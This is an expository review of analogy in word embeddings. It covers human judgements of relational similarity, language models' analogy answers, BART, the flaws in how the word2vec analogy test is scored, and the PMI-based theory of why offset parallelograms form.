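In word2vec and GloVe, the offset between "mother" and "baby" is fixed. It can blend several relations or leave some out, but it can't represent one relation when compared with the nurse's offset and another when compared with the frog's. To be close to both offsets, it would have to lie between them, and if it were very close to both, they would also have to be close to each other. The order of the pairs doesn't affect the calculation either.

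Peterson and colleagues conceded that a model might keep one point for each word and still use context to determine which relation a pair expresses. A parallelogram model might also work if its word vectors changed with context. Transformers compute such vectors, so the violations count against static embeddings but leave open whether offsets inside a language model could fit human judgements better.

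In *Predicting Human Judgments of Relational Similarity*, Snefjella, Ichien and colleagues (2022) put each word pair into the sentence "A is related to B", ran it through three early transformer models, and took the offset between the two words' vectors at each layer. The best layer of GPT-2 had a correlation of .34 with the ratings from the second experiment, the best layer of BERT .27 and the best layer of RoBERTa .22, all higher than word2vec. But each sentence contained only one pair, so "mother: baby" still had the same offset whatever pair it was compared with. These vectors may fit the average rating better, but they can't reproduce an effect of order.

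### Producing analogies and judging them

Liu and colleagues responded to the earlier findings by asking whether the parallelogram describes good analogies correctly, but people often give poor answers when they have to come up with their own, perhaps because they are in a hurry or can't think of the best word. If so, a model of good analogies would fit people's judgements well but their answers badly.

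The researchers gave 846 of the earlier problems to six language models: two from OpenAI, two versions of Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma 3. Each model answered each problem 40 times. They then recruited 390 people to rate how similar the second relation was to the first in 4,048 completed analogies, some with human answers and some with answers from the models.

Raters slightly preferred the answers of five of the six models to human answers. The largest average advantage, for GPT-5-mini, was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. The gap was larger for some analogies. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ?", the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62, while the models' answer, "shock", scored 6.38.

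For each problem, the researchers then asked what predicted the difference between the models' rating and the human rating. They measured parallelogram alignment as the cosine between the offsets B − A and D − C in GloVe. The standardised coefficient for alignment, β, was 0.21 or 0.23, depending on which rival rule was in the regression. Where the models' advantage in alignment was one standard deviation larger, their advantage in ratings tended to be about a fifth of a standard deviation larger. Closeness to C had a small negative effect (β = −0.10). Raters also tended to favour less common words, but alignment still predicted the rating difference after the researchers controlled for word frequency.

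The models' advantage came from the weaker human answers. People gave many uncommon, weaker answers to a typical problem, while the models mostly repeated a few responses. The most common answer made up 64% of human responses and 85% of the models'. When the researchers compared only these most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did worse. Yet alignment still predicted whether raters preferred the human or the model answer, with β again around 0.2. This is the best evidence that the alignment effect is more than a by-product of careless human answers.

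People's judgements of analogies follow the parallelogram in a way that closeness to C can't explain, but the relationship is modest. Across the rated analogies, ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the cosine between the two offsets and 0.16 with how close the answer lay to B − A + C. These correlations account for about 4% and 3% of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest is noise, and some reflects real disagreement about what the relation is. For "diary is to person as biography is to ?", people mostly answered "author" and the models answered "subject", and both are defensible.

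### Retuning the space

GloVe is not trained to form parallelograms, so Liu and colleagues also tried to make its parallelograms more accurate. They collected 4,422 word pairs covering 81 relations, combined pairs that share a relation into 123,454 analogies, and trained a small adapter on them. The adapter applies one learned transformation to every GloVe vector so that B − A + C lands closer to D. Before training, they removed any word pair that appeared in the human or model responses.

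After retuning, the parallelogram's top prediction matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%, and its top ten contained 29.9% of them, up from 22.4%. The top prediction also matched 13.0% of the language models' answers, up from 6.3%. The correlation between human ratings of answers and the answers' closeness to B − A + C rose from 0.16 to 0.24, so closeness accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings, up from about 3%.

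The paper presents this as its strongest evidence that judgements follow relational geometry in general, not just a quirk of GloVe. It is a proper held-out test for word pairs, but less so for relations, because the training set and the test problems drew on the same catalogue of relation types. Retuning also changes the theory. The 1973 model was attractive because relations emerged from a space fitted only to the similarity of items, whereas the retuned space was explicitly trained on which pairs share a relation.

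C:D similarity still had the better average rank after retuning, placing human answers at position 17,800 on average, compared with 39,269 for the parallelogram. Liu and colleagues reply that a few very bad misses dominate this average. One per cent of the human answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average rank, and it should not matter whether a rule places a word it has missed at 5,000 or 50,000. Near the top of the list, the parallelogram recovered more human answers than C:D similarity, down to about rank 33 before retuning and about rank 93 afterwards.

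That is a good defence against the averages, but a weaker one against the original comparison. Peterson and colleagues counted how often each rule ranked an answer better, so one very bad answer couldn't count for more than any other. But their count also gives very bad answers the same weight as nearly right ones, so both results can hold: the parallelogram is better at the few best candidates, and C:D similarity is better across the broad range of answers people give. C:D similarity had the same broad advantage on language models' answers. Models don't get rushed or tired, so Liu and colleagues doubt that human haste explains the advantage. They suggest that most good answers have the right relation to C and are also similar to it, as "queen" is to "king".

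### Alignment inside the language models

The models' answers fit parallelograms in GloVe, so the models might find those answers by completing parallelograms in their own word vectors. Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea in the four models whose internal states they could read. They took word vectors from the residual stream at every fourth layer, computed the same alignment between offsets, and checked how well it predicted the human ratings.

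Parallelogram alignment in the language models predicted human ratings much less well than alignment in GloVe did. GloVe's β was 0.19, while the language models' β, averaged over layers, was 0.09 for Gemma 3, 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and the smaller Qwen, and 0.03 for the larger Qwen. These figures are for words presented alone. The prediction was weaker still when the researchers took the vectors from the full sentence "king is to queen as man is to woman". Because these models read from left to right, the second pair's vectors could depend on the first pair, but this context did not make the offsets fit human ratings any better.

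Differences in method may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that GPT-2's offsets beat word2vec's. The two studies compared different static vectors, and Snefjella and colleagues reported the best layer of each model, whereas Liu and colleagues combined the layers. Snefjella and colleagues also rescaled every unit, because a few units in a transformer can have values so large that they dominate any measure of distance. Low alignment in a residual stream may therefore partly reflect the way it is measured.

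The test shows that offsets between word vectors in these models are a poor guide to which analogies people like. Even taken at face value, it doesn't show how the models arrive at their answers, because nobody changed an offset to see whether the answer changed. A model could store a relation in some other part of its activations, or compute it only when it produces the last word. But the result does show that a system can produce answers that form parallelograms in another model's vector space without having clear parallelograms in its own.

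### Learned relations

Another group of psychologists uses a model called BART (Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations), which also starts from word vectors but learns relations from examples instead of assuming that subtraction yields them. Ichien, Lu and Holyoak (2022) describe how it works in *Predicting Patterns of Similarity Among Abstract Semantic Relations*.

BART starts with the word2vec vectors of two words, joined end to end. It adds a copy of these numbers reordered by how much the two words differ on each dimension, because the dimensions that separate "hot" from "cold" need not be the ones that separate "rich" from "poor". BART learns each of 79 relations from 20 word pairs that have the relation and about 70 that don't. One regression selects the useful numbers, and a second estimates their weights. After training, BART can compute the probability that each of the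 79 relations holds between any two words, and these 79 probabilities form its vector for the relation between them. The pair "friend" and "enemy" might score highly on contrast and somewhat on similarity.

To test the model, the researchers asked students to arrange 27 word pairs on a screen so that pairs with similar relations lay close together. The first experiment used 95 students and relations of similarity, contrast and cause. The second used 94 students and relations of class membership, part and whole, and space and time. As a baseline, they compared word pairs by the meanings of their words alone, joining each pair's two vectors end to end without extracting a relation.

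| Method | Correlation with judgements, experiment 1 | Correlation with judgements, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BART | .57 | .79 |
| Word vectors end to end | .39 | .60 |
| Offsets | .04 | .35 |
| BART without its final power step | .35 | .41 |

The offsets did worse than the baseline in both experiments. After the researchers removed what the baseline could explain, the offsets explained none of the remainder, but BART explained some of it.

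BART's result in the last row needs some caution. Before comparing two relation vectors, the model raises every probability to the fifth power, which makes the most likely relations count for much more. Without that step, BART also falls below the baseline. The researchers also gave it extra training in telling similarity from contrast, and without this its correlation in the first experiment dropped to .30. The test pairs were among its training examples. When the researchers removed them and retrained BART, it still explained part of the judgements that the baseline could not (correlations of .24 and .40).

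Snefjella and colleagues compared BART with the three transformers on the ratings from Peterson and colleagues. BART's correlation was .46, against .34 for GPT-2's best layer, though these word pairs again came from the collection on which BART trains. They also tested the models on 80 separate analogies, each with two options, where the wrong option was also close to C. For "artificial is to natural as friend is to ?", for example, the options were "enemy" and "relative". BART chose correctly 84% of the time, the same as people. GPT-2's best layer reached 80% and word2vec's offsets 69%. Snefjella and colleagues note that they did not test larger models or let any model write its own answer, so the comparison covers only offsets inside older models.

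BART's success suggests that static word vectors contain a good deal of information about relations, including relations that don't appear as a constant offset. A trained readout can recover some information about "contrast" from word2vec, for example, even though word2vec has few parallelograms for that relation. But BART computes one fixed vector for each pair and compares vectors by their cosine, so it can't produce the order effects either. Its 79 separate probabilities would make it easier to emphasise care in one comparison and parenthood in another, but BART would need a further mechanism to do this.

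### Structure mapping

An even more basic limitation is that A:B::C:D contains only one relation on each side. Comparing an atom to the solar system requires several relations to match at once. The sun attracts the planets and they revolve around it, just as the nucleus attracts the electrons and they revolve around it. The sun and the nucleus correspond because they have the same role in their systems, although they hardly resemble each other as objects.

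Peterson and colleagues summarise the structure-mapping theory that the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. In this theory, an analogy maps a set of relations from one group of objects to another. It gives priority to higher-order relations, which connect other relations, as in "the attraction causes the revolving". The theory covers far more of human analogy than the parallelogram does, but it assumes that the relations already exist as explicit symbols, and finding the best mapping between large systems takes a great deal of computation. The parallelogram model avoids both problems because it derives a relation from any two vectors and compares it with another in a single step.

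Holyoak et al. describe an attempt to combine the two approaches. Their program represents each system as a network, with word2vec vectors as nodes and relation vectors from BART as links, and looks for the matching in which paired nodes and paired links are as similar as possible. On 20 scientific analogies and everyday metaphors, it matched 85% of the terms correctly, compared with 88% for people. Humans still had to pick out the key words of each system beforehand.

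## How word-vector analogies are scored

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec and wrote 19,544 analogy questions to compare its vectors with those of other models. A computer could mark the answers, whereas earlier papers had mostly printed a few words with their nearest neighbours and left readers to judge the quality. The test became the standard evidence that word vectors form parallelograms, so the strength of that evidence depends on how the test is scored.

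### The 2013 test

The questions cover 14 relations. Five, with 8,869 questions, concern meaning or knowledge of the world, such as capitals (Athens and Greece), currencies (Angola and kwanza) and gender (brother and sister). The other nine, with 10,675 questions, are mostly grammatical, such as plurals (mouse and mice) and comparatives (great and greater).

The researchers listed word pairs for each relation by hand, then joined two pairs at a time to make questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. The 506 gender questions come from 23 pairs, each joined to each of the other 22. Because each pair appears in many questions, the test has far fewer independent items than questions. Relations with long lists also dominate the total. Capitals make up more than a quarter of the test, and gender less than 3%.

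A program marks each question A:B::C:D in four steps:

1. It looks up the vectors for A, B and C and computes the target, B − A + C.
2. It computes the cosine between the target and every word in the vocabulary.
3. It removes A, B and C from the list of candidates.
4. It picks the candidate with the highest cosine and marks the question correct only if that word is exactly D. Even a synonym of D counts as wrong.

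The third step appears in the paper only as a remark in parentheses.

Guessing would score close to zero because the vocabulary can contain a million words. When Mikolov and colleagues trained several models on the same text, vectors from an older recurrent network scored 9% on semantic questions and 36% on syntactic ones. Vectors from skip-gram, the version of word2vec that predicts nearby words from each word, scored 55% and 59%. The best skip-gram model, with 1,000 numbers per word and six billion words of news as training text, scored 65.6% overall. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using a single pair's offset added about ten percentage points. We would expect this if each offset contains something common to the relation and much that is specific to the pair.

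The paper also lists some answers, including wrong ones. For "copper is to Cu as uranium is to ?", the answer was "plutonium". For "Berlusconi is to Silvio as Putin is to ?", it was "Medvedev", and for "Microsoft is to Ballmer as Google is to ?", it was "Yahoo". Each of these wrong answers is closely associated with C but doesn't have the required relation to it.

### What removing the input words does

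The third step can change the answer. Suppose "king" is at (3, 0) and "queen" at (3, 1), as before, but "man" is at (1, 0) and "woman" at (1, 0.3). The only other word is "castle", at (4.5, 0.5). The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 0.3), so the target is (3, 0.3). This example uses straight-line distance because two dimensions leave too little room for angles to be useful. The target is 0.3 from "king", 0.7 from "queen" and 1.5 from "castle". The nearest word is "king", which was part of the question. Once the program removes "king", the answer becomes "queen" and the question counts as correct.

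If we replace the gender offset with an irrelevant one, (0.2, 0), the target moves to (3.2, 0), which is 0.2 from "king", 1.0 from "queen" and 1.4 from "castle". With "king" excluded, "queen" is still the answer. The same happens if we subtract the gender offset instead of adding it, because (3, −0.3) is 1.3 from "queen" and 1.7 from "castle". "Queen" is the closest word to "king" in this space, so almost any small step from "king" gives the right answer.

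Real word vectors behave similarly. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the 2013 questions on skip-gram vectors without excluding the input words. The word nearest to the target was C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%. The test is supposed to show how the space is arranged, and a rule excluding the input words is not part of that arrangement, though Linzen concedes that a sensible person would also rule them out.

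Why does C win so often? Levy and Goldberg, two computational linguists, pointed out in 2014 that if every vector has length 1, ranking words by their cosine to B − A + C is the same as ranking them by

cos(*x*, B) − cos(*x*, A) + cos(*x*, C).

The rule therefore looks for a word *x* that is similar to B and to C but not to A. For C itself the last term takes its maximum value of 1, which gives it a head start. A little algebra shows that D overtakes C only if

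cos(B − A, D − C) > |D − C| / (2 |B − A|),

where the bars stand for length. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them has to be above 0.5, so the angle between them has to be less than 60°. The same condition decides which word is nearer by straight-line distance.

C can thus score highest because the first offset is too short, as in the example with "king", or because the two offsets point in different directions. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggested that the offsets were too short. But Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The problem is their direction, since the average cosine between offsets was below 0.3 in each of the four broad types of relation studied.

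Suppose all the word vectors have length 1 and the cosine between C and D is 0.5, which makes the offset between them also have length 1. Suppose the A–B offset has the same length, is perpendicular to C and has a cosine of 0.3 with the C–D offset. We can score each word by its dot product with the target (multiply the matching entries and add the results), which here ranks words in the same order as the cosine. C scores 1 and D scores 0.8. D gets 0.5 from its closeness to C and 0.3 from the agreement between the offsets. Fournier and colleagues split up real scores in this way and also found that the closeness between C and D was the largest part.

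The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) is a 2016 collection with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. On its questions about inflection (grammatical forms such as "follow" and "follows"), word2vec scored 68.6% when the input words were excluded from the possible answers and 9.9% when they were allowed.

### Rules that ignore the relation

If the full rule succeeds mainly because the answer is close to the words in the question, simpler rules should also score well. Linzen tried several on the 2013 questions. One returns the word nearest to C, which is the C:D similarity rule that predicted human answers so well. Another leaves out only A and returns the word closest to B + C. With vectors trained on five words of context on either side, the full rule answered 60% of the questions correctly, the B + C rule about 31% and C alone about 24%.

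The full rule beat these baselines on every relation, so the offset contributes something. But its accuracy ranged from 13% to 90% across the 14 relations, and its advantage over the baselines also varied. For plurals, the nearest word to C was correct 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the correct word 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore mainly shows that plurals are close to their singulars, as "bananas" is to "banana".

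Linzen also reversed the questions, so that "Chicago is to Illinois as Stockton is to ?" became "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to ?". Reversing a question leaves its parallelogram unchanged, so accuracy should stay similar if the test measures only offsets. Instead, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points, with drops from 69% to 17% for American cities and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals. The cities are partly a special case, because a state has many cities and only one counts as correct, but that doesn't apply to capitals. Across relations, the change in accuracy after reversal had a correlation of .72 with the change for the rule that uses only C.

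Comparing scores with the baselines can also reverse a ranking of models. Of the three sets of vectors Linzen tested, those trained on two words of context on each side had the lowest accuracy, 53%, but gave the best evidence for consistent offsets, beating the C-only rule by 42 points. Vectors trained on ten words on each side scored 58% and beat the rule by 33 points.

Rogers and colleagues found the same dependence on closeness in the 98,000 questions of BATS. With GloVe vectors, the standard rule was right on 59% of questions about inflection, 26% about encyclopaedic facts and 8% about word formation (such as "home" and "homeless"). Accuracy fell steadily as the distance between C and D grew, and word2vec showed the same trend. They argue that no vector space could do well on every relation by this standard, because a word takes part in hundreds of relations and its partners can't all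 be among its closest neighbours. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on whether the test's writers happened to choose relations whose words lie close together.

Removing the input words can also lower the score. In "snow is to white as sugar is to ?", the right answer is "white", but the program can't choose it because it is one of the input words. This explains why accuracy dropped again for questions where B and D were almost identical.

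Even a simple relation can have irregular offsets. Rogers and colleagues tested the analogy "acquire" is to "reacquire" as "marry" is to "remarry", then replaced the first pair with nine other verbs and their *re-* forms. "Marry" and "remarry" stayed the same, so their closeness could not explain any difference in the results. Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". The other pairs led to "fiancée", "betrothed", "eloped", "marries" or "marrying".

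Word vectors contain information that the offset rule misses, and other methods, such as BART and LRCos, can extract it. Rogers and colleagues also tested LRCos, which trains a classifier on many examples of the kind of word wanted. To find "queen", it learns what female words have in common from examples such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", then picks a word that is both female and close to "king". LRCos was far more accurate than the offset rule, and its accuracy didn't drop when the input words stayed in the list. However, it uses many examples where the offset rule uses one, and it needs relations whose answers form a coherent class. Like the offset rule, it also did better when D was close to C.

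### Which relations do better than closeness predicts

*What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality* (Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov, 2017) measured the offset's contribution over a much wider range of relations, pooling four test sets to get 152,251 questions in 147 categories. It scored each question by the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank instead of marking it right or wrong, so first place earns 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1.

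Their baseline was generous. It took the rank of D by closeness to B or by closeness to C, whichever was better for that question. No one could use this rule to answer questions, because it requires knowing the answer, but it sets a demanding standard. The average gain of the offset rule over this baseline was:

- 0.42 for named entities, such as countries and their capitals;
- 0.35 for inflection;
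- 0.11 for word formation;
- zero, to three decimal places, for relations between the meanings of ordinary words, such as antonyms and parts of wholes.

Relations between male and female words were the exception in the last group. On the gender questions from 2013, the average reciprocal rank rose from 0.62 to 0.93. "King" and "queen", the most famous example of the parallelogram, are therefore a poor guide to other relations, because they come from the only kind of relation between ordinary words where Finley and colleagues found a clear benefit. They think relations do well when they change a word's typical neighbours in a small number of regular ways, which the next section discusses.

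Results for named entities need more caution because the baseline accounts for closeness to B or to C, but not to both at once. In "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to ?", "Norway" is similar to "Greece" (B) because both are countries, and close to "Oslo" (C) because texts mention the two together. A search for a country close to "Oslo" therefore finds "Norway" without any consistent offset from capital to country. Linzen's B + C rule is roughly this search, and with wide context windows it accounted for much of the accuracy on well-known capitals.

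### Comparing the offsets directly

A more direct approach is to test whether the offsets for a relation are parallel, without trying to find D. Fournier and colleagues averaged the cosines between all the offsets for a relation and called the result the offset concentration score, but this score can be high for the wrong reason.

Country-to-capital offsets can be nearly parallel even when they don't encode which capital belongs to which country. Suppose France is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1), Paris at (10, 1) and Beijing at (10, 0). The offsets from France to Paris and from China to Beijing are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. But the mismatched offsets, from France to Beijing and from China to Paris, are both (10, 0), with a cosine of 1. All four offsets are long and point in nearly the same direction because the countries lie in one region and the capitals in another.

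To test for this, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the second words within each relation, so that France might go with Beijing and China with Ottawa. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine picked at random from the correct offsets is higher than one picked from the shuffled offsets. A score of 1 means that the correct offsets are always more parallel, and 0.5 is chance. For comparison, they also measured average cosines for mismatched categories, such as singular nouns joined at random to words from an unrelated list. The results for word2vec were:

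| Relation type in BATS | Average cosine, correct pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Average cosine, mismatched categories | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (follow: follows) | .295 | .111 | .175 | .851 |
| Word formation (home: homeless) | .156 | .088 | .173 | .679 |
| Encyclopaedic (Athens: Greece) | .198 | .170 | .223 | .559 |
| Lexical (up: down) | .031 | .015 | .134 | .539 |

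In three of the four rows, random pairings of words from unrelated categories had more parallel offsets than the real relation. Offsets between completely random words had an average cosine of zero, so the parallelism comes from how words cluster by category. A positive average cosine is therefore not evidence of a relation without a comparison with shuffled pairs.

By that comparison, word2vec encodes inflection as a fairly consistent offset, and word formation less consistently. Encyclopaedic and lexical relations score only slightly above chance on average, although each row combines ten relations and some may score much higher than others. Inflection was also the most consistent type in GloVe and three of the other four sets of vectors in the study.

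The standard test suggests more regularity than this for encyclopaedic relations, because clustering and closeness raise its scores. It can also miss real regularity. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built partly from a database of general knowledge, had the highest pairing consistency for all four types, including .924 for inflection. Yet it scored only 36% on the standard test's inflection questions, about half of word2vec's 68.6%. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) holds that word vectors encode some regularities as directions, beyond similarity, but that the standard test is not a useful way to measure them.

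### Cosines depend on the coordinates

All these measures rely on angles, and angles depend on how we scale the space. An affine map multiplies every vector by the same matrix M and then adds the same vector *t*. It can stretch, shear, rotate or shift the whole space. The shift cancels when we take an offset:

(MB + *t*) − (MA + *t*) = M(B − A).

If B − A equals D − C, then M(B − A) equals M(D − C) for any linear map M, so an exact parallelogram stays exact under any affine map. If the parallelogram is only approximate, the map can change the cosine between its offsets. For example, the offsets (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. Stretching the second coordinate tenfold turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, while stretching the first coordinate tenfold raises the cosine to 0.9998. Whenever two offsets don't lie along the same line, some stretch will make them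 perpendicular and another will make them as nearly parallel as we like.

Shifting every word vector by the same amount doesn't change the offsets between words, but it does change the cosines, which the 2013 rule uses. For example, the cosine between "king" at (3, 0) and "queen" at (3, 1) is 0.95. Shifting every vector two units to the left moves them to (1, 0) and (1, 1) and lowers the cosine to 0.71.

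This matters more because training only partly fixes the coordinates. Word2vec makes its predictions from the dot product of a word's vector and a separate vector for the neighbouring word. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix M and every neighbour vector by the transpose of M's inverse, the dot products and predictions stay the same, but the cosines between word vectors can be quite different. In practice, the starting values and training procedure determine which version we get. The single transformation that Liu and colleagues used to retune GloVe shows in practice how much the choice can affect parallelograms.

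Comparing the correct pairs with shuffled ones helps because stretching the space affects both sets, but the stretch may not affect them equally. A pairing consistency of .851 therefore describes the space as trained, and another version of the same model could predict equally well but score higher or lower.

### Testing a direction under new conditions

An invertible affine change of coordinates does not affect whether a flat boundary separates two groups of points, because the boundary moves with the points and each point stays on its own side. This makes it natural to ask whether a boundary fitted to some examples also works for others.

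Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) studied this question in monkeys in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys learned to respond to four images by holding or releasing a button under two sets of rules, or contexts. The experimenters switched between the contexts without warning. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons and treated their average firing rates in each condition as a point in space.

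Neuroscientists call a probe a decoder. An ordinary decoder is trained on some trials from all eight conditions and predicts the context on other trials from the same eight. Bernardi and colleagues also trained decoders on only some of the conditions and tested them on the rest. For example, they might train a decoder to tell the contexts apart using three conditions from each, then test it on the fourth. They call accuracy on the held-out conditions cross-condition generalisation performance.

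The two tests can give very different results. Shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could read the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, while the cross-condition decoder was at chance. The neurons encoded the context, but not in a way that generalized from some conditions to others. The toy space with "actor" and "actress" in the first section would fail the cross-condition test for a similar reason.

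Bernardi and colleagues found the same kind of contrast in a small artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. An ordinary decoder could read all 35 splits from the network's last hidden layer, which alone would have suggested 35 concepts. Only the two splits that the network had learned to report passed the cross-condition test.

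The monkeys' results also hint that the brain may use the structure that cross-condition accuracy measures. Before an image appeared, cross-condition accuracy for the context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower, depending on the brain area, on trials where the monkey went on to make a mistake. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not differ significantly. This is only a correlation, because nobody changed the firing rates to see whether the monkeys' choices would change.

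The paper's other measure, the parallelism score, is closer to the word-vector tests. For each variable, it pairs every condition on one side with a condition on the other and averages the cosines between the pairs' offsets. Four conditions on each side allow 24 pairings, and the score is the highest average among them. Bernardi and colleagues used the highest average because they didn't want to assume which pairing was correct, but this makes the score unsuitable for testing a relation such as "capital of". In the space with France and China, the wrong pairs would give the highest average, a perfect 1. A cross-condition decoder would also succeed there, since a boundary between France and Paris also separates China from Beijing.

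Whether that is a fault depends on the claim. For a claim about a concept such as "capital city" or "female", we want a direction that separates new examples, and the pairing is irrelevant. To test whether the offset encodes a relation between particular words, we need a comparison with shuffled pairs.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, connect parallel offsets to cross-condition decoding with a formula. Suppose a probe learns to separate two groups in one condition, using the offset between their averages as its direction, and we then apply it in a second condition. Let α be the cosine between the offsets in the two conditions, and let *s* be the distance between the groups in the second condition, divided by their spread along the probe's direction. If the probe's readings follow a bell curve, its error rate is approximately

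Φ(−α*s* / 2),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With *s* = 4, a perfectly parallel offset gives an error rate of 2%. If α is 0.3, about the average for inflection in word2vec, the error rate is 27%. At zero it is 50%, and if the offset reverses, the probe does worse than guessing. A cosine that looks low may therefore still be useful when the groups are far enough apart. The formula assumes that someone has moved the probe's threshold to the midpoint between the two groups in the new condition. A probe that keeps its old threshold could do much worse, even if the offsets are exactly parallel.

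Yang and colleagues also tested the connection in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, using 18 concepts, each consisting of 80 word pairs in two languages, such as "man" and "hombre". They replaced a nonlinear function just before the point of measurement with one that leaves its input unchanged. Their theory predicted that this would make the offsets more parallel, and the cosine rose for all 18 concepts. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

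## Why training on text produces parallelograms

Word2vec is trained only to predict which words occur near which others. Nothing in its training rewards parallelograms, yet some relations, especially inflection, appear as fairly consistent offsets between word vectors. The explanation starts with the properties the vectors need for accurate prediction.

### The table behind the vectors

Word2vec compares a word's vector with a separate context vector for the neighbouring word. In the usual version, the model trains on *k* fake pairs for every real pair of neighbouring words. The second word of each fake pair is drawn at random. The model converts the dot product of the two vectors into a probability that the pair is real.

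In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out the ideal value of that dot product. Suppose a pair turns up R times as a real pair and F times as a fake one. The best estimate of the probability that it is real is R/(R + F). Word2vec converts a dot product *x* into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and the two agree when *x* = log(R/F). Since F is *k* times the number of meetings we would expect by chance,

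word · context = PMI − log *k*,

where PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts.

For example, suppose a text contains a million neighbouring pairs, with "king" as the word in 1,000 of them and "throne" as the neighbour in 500. By chance, they would appear together 0.5 times on average. If they appear together 50 times, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is log 100, or about 4.6. With five fake pairs for every real one, the ideal dot product is 4.6 − log 5, or about 3.0.

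The ideal dot products form a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Training factorises this table, meaning that it searches for two lists of vectors whose dot products reproduce it. The fit can only be approximate because the vectors are much shorter than the table's rows. In Levy and Goldberg's experiment on Wikipedia, the table had 189,533 rows and as many columns, while each vector had between 100 and 1,000 numbers. Word2vec came within about 6 to 7% of the best possible value of its training objective with 1,000 numbers per vector, and missed it by 8 to 39% with 100, depending on *k*. Training gives more weight to fitting frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this weighting helps with analogies, because word2vec beat a method that factorised a similar table with equal weight on every cell.

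GloVe instead fits the logarithm of the raw count, minus one adjustable constant for each of the two words. If those constants end up near the logarithms of the words' frequencies, the result is again PMI, shifted by a fixed amount.

### When two offsets match

PMI can also be written as log [p(*x* | king) / p(*x*)], where p(*x* | king) is the probability that a neighbour of "king" is the word *x*. If we subtract the same expression for "queen", both p(*x*) and log *k* cancel:

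context(*x*) · (king − queen) = log [p(*x* | king) / p(*x* | queen)].

The offset between two words therefore encodes, for every context word *x*, how much more often *x* occurs near one than near the other. Now suppose that

p(*x* | king) / p(*x* | queen) = p(*x* | man) / p(*x* | woman)

for every *x*. Then every context vector has a dot product of zero with the difference between the two offsets, (king − queen) − (man − woman). If the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. The offsets must be equal, and the four words form a parallelogram. The argument also runs backwards, from equal offsets to equal ratios.

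*GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation* proposed this condition in 2014. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved it for word2vec, assuming that the vectors fit the table perfectly.

Real text probably comes close to the condition for many context words. "She" might be about eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", and the same for "woman" and "man". "Throne" may be about equally common near both words in each pair. But "bee" is surely far more common near "queen" than near "king", with no matching difference between "woman" and "man", and each such word makes the two offsets less alike.

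The condition also suggests why some relations form better parallelograms than others. Changing "follow" to "follows" makes "they" rarer nearby and "she" more common, and changing "ask" to "asks" has much the same effect. Changing "hot" to "cold" replaces "oven" with "ice", but changing "rich" to "poor" affects a different set of neighbours. This fits the earlier findings that inflection has fairly consistent offsets while antonyms have almost none. The condition can't explain why text should come close to satisfying it, or how close text must come for vectors with a few hundred dimensions to form parallelograms.

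### What different explanations assume

Arora and colleagues, in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), add a model of how people produce text. A hidden vector represents the current topic and drifts in small random steps. Each word has a fixed vector, and the closer its direction is to the topic vector's, the more likely the word is to appear. They also assume that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Averaging over the possible topics then makes the dot product of two word vectors approximately equal to their PMI, and preserves the parallelogram despite small departures from the ratio condition. But as Ethayarajh and colleagues note, other researchers have found that real word2vec vectors do not spread out evenly.

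Ethayarajh and colleagues make no assumptions about topics, but they do assume that the vectors fit the table exactly, that each context vector is a scaled copy of the word vector, and that every word has the same chance of appearing near itself. Under these conditions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly with log [p(*x* | *y*) · p(*y* | *x*)], which measures how readily each word predicts the other. Four words form a parallelogram when the word pairs on opposite sides have equal values of this quantity and all four points lie in one plane.

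This makes predictions that they tested on Wikipedia. Across random word pairs, distance had a correlation of 0.50 with the negative of this quantity. Accuracy was lower for relations whose pairs varied more in this quantity, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 14 relations of the 2013 test. They also found that the vectors fit frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. Accuracy was 95% for well-known countries and their capitals, which had a median of about 3,400 co-occurrences, and 9% for countries and their currencies, which had a median of 19.

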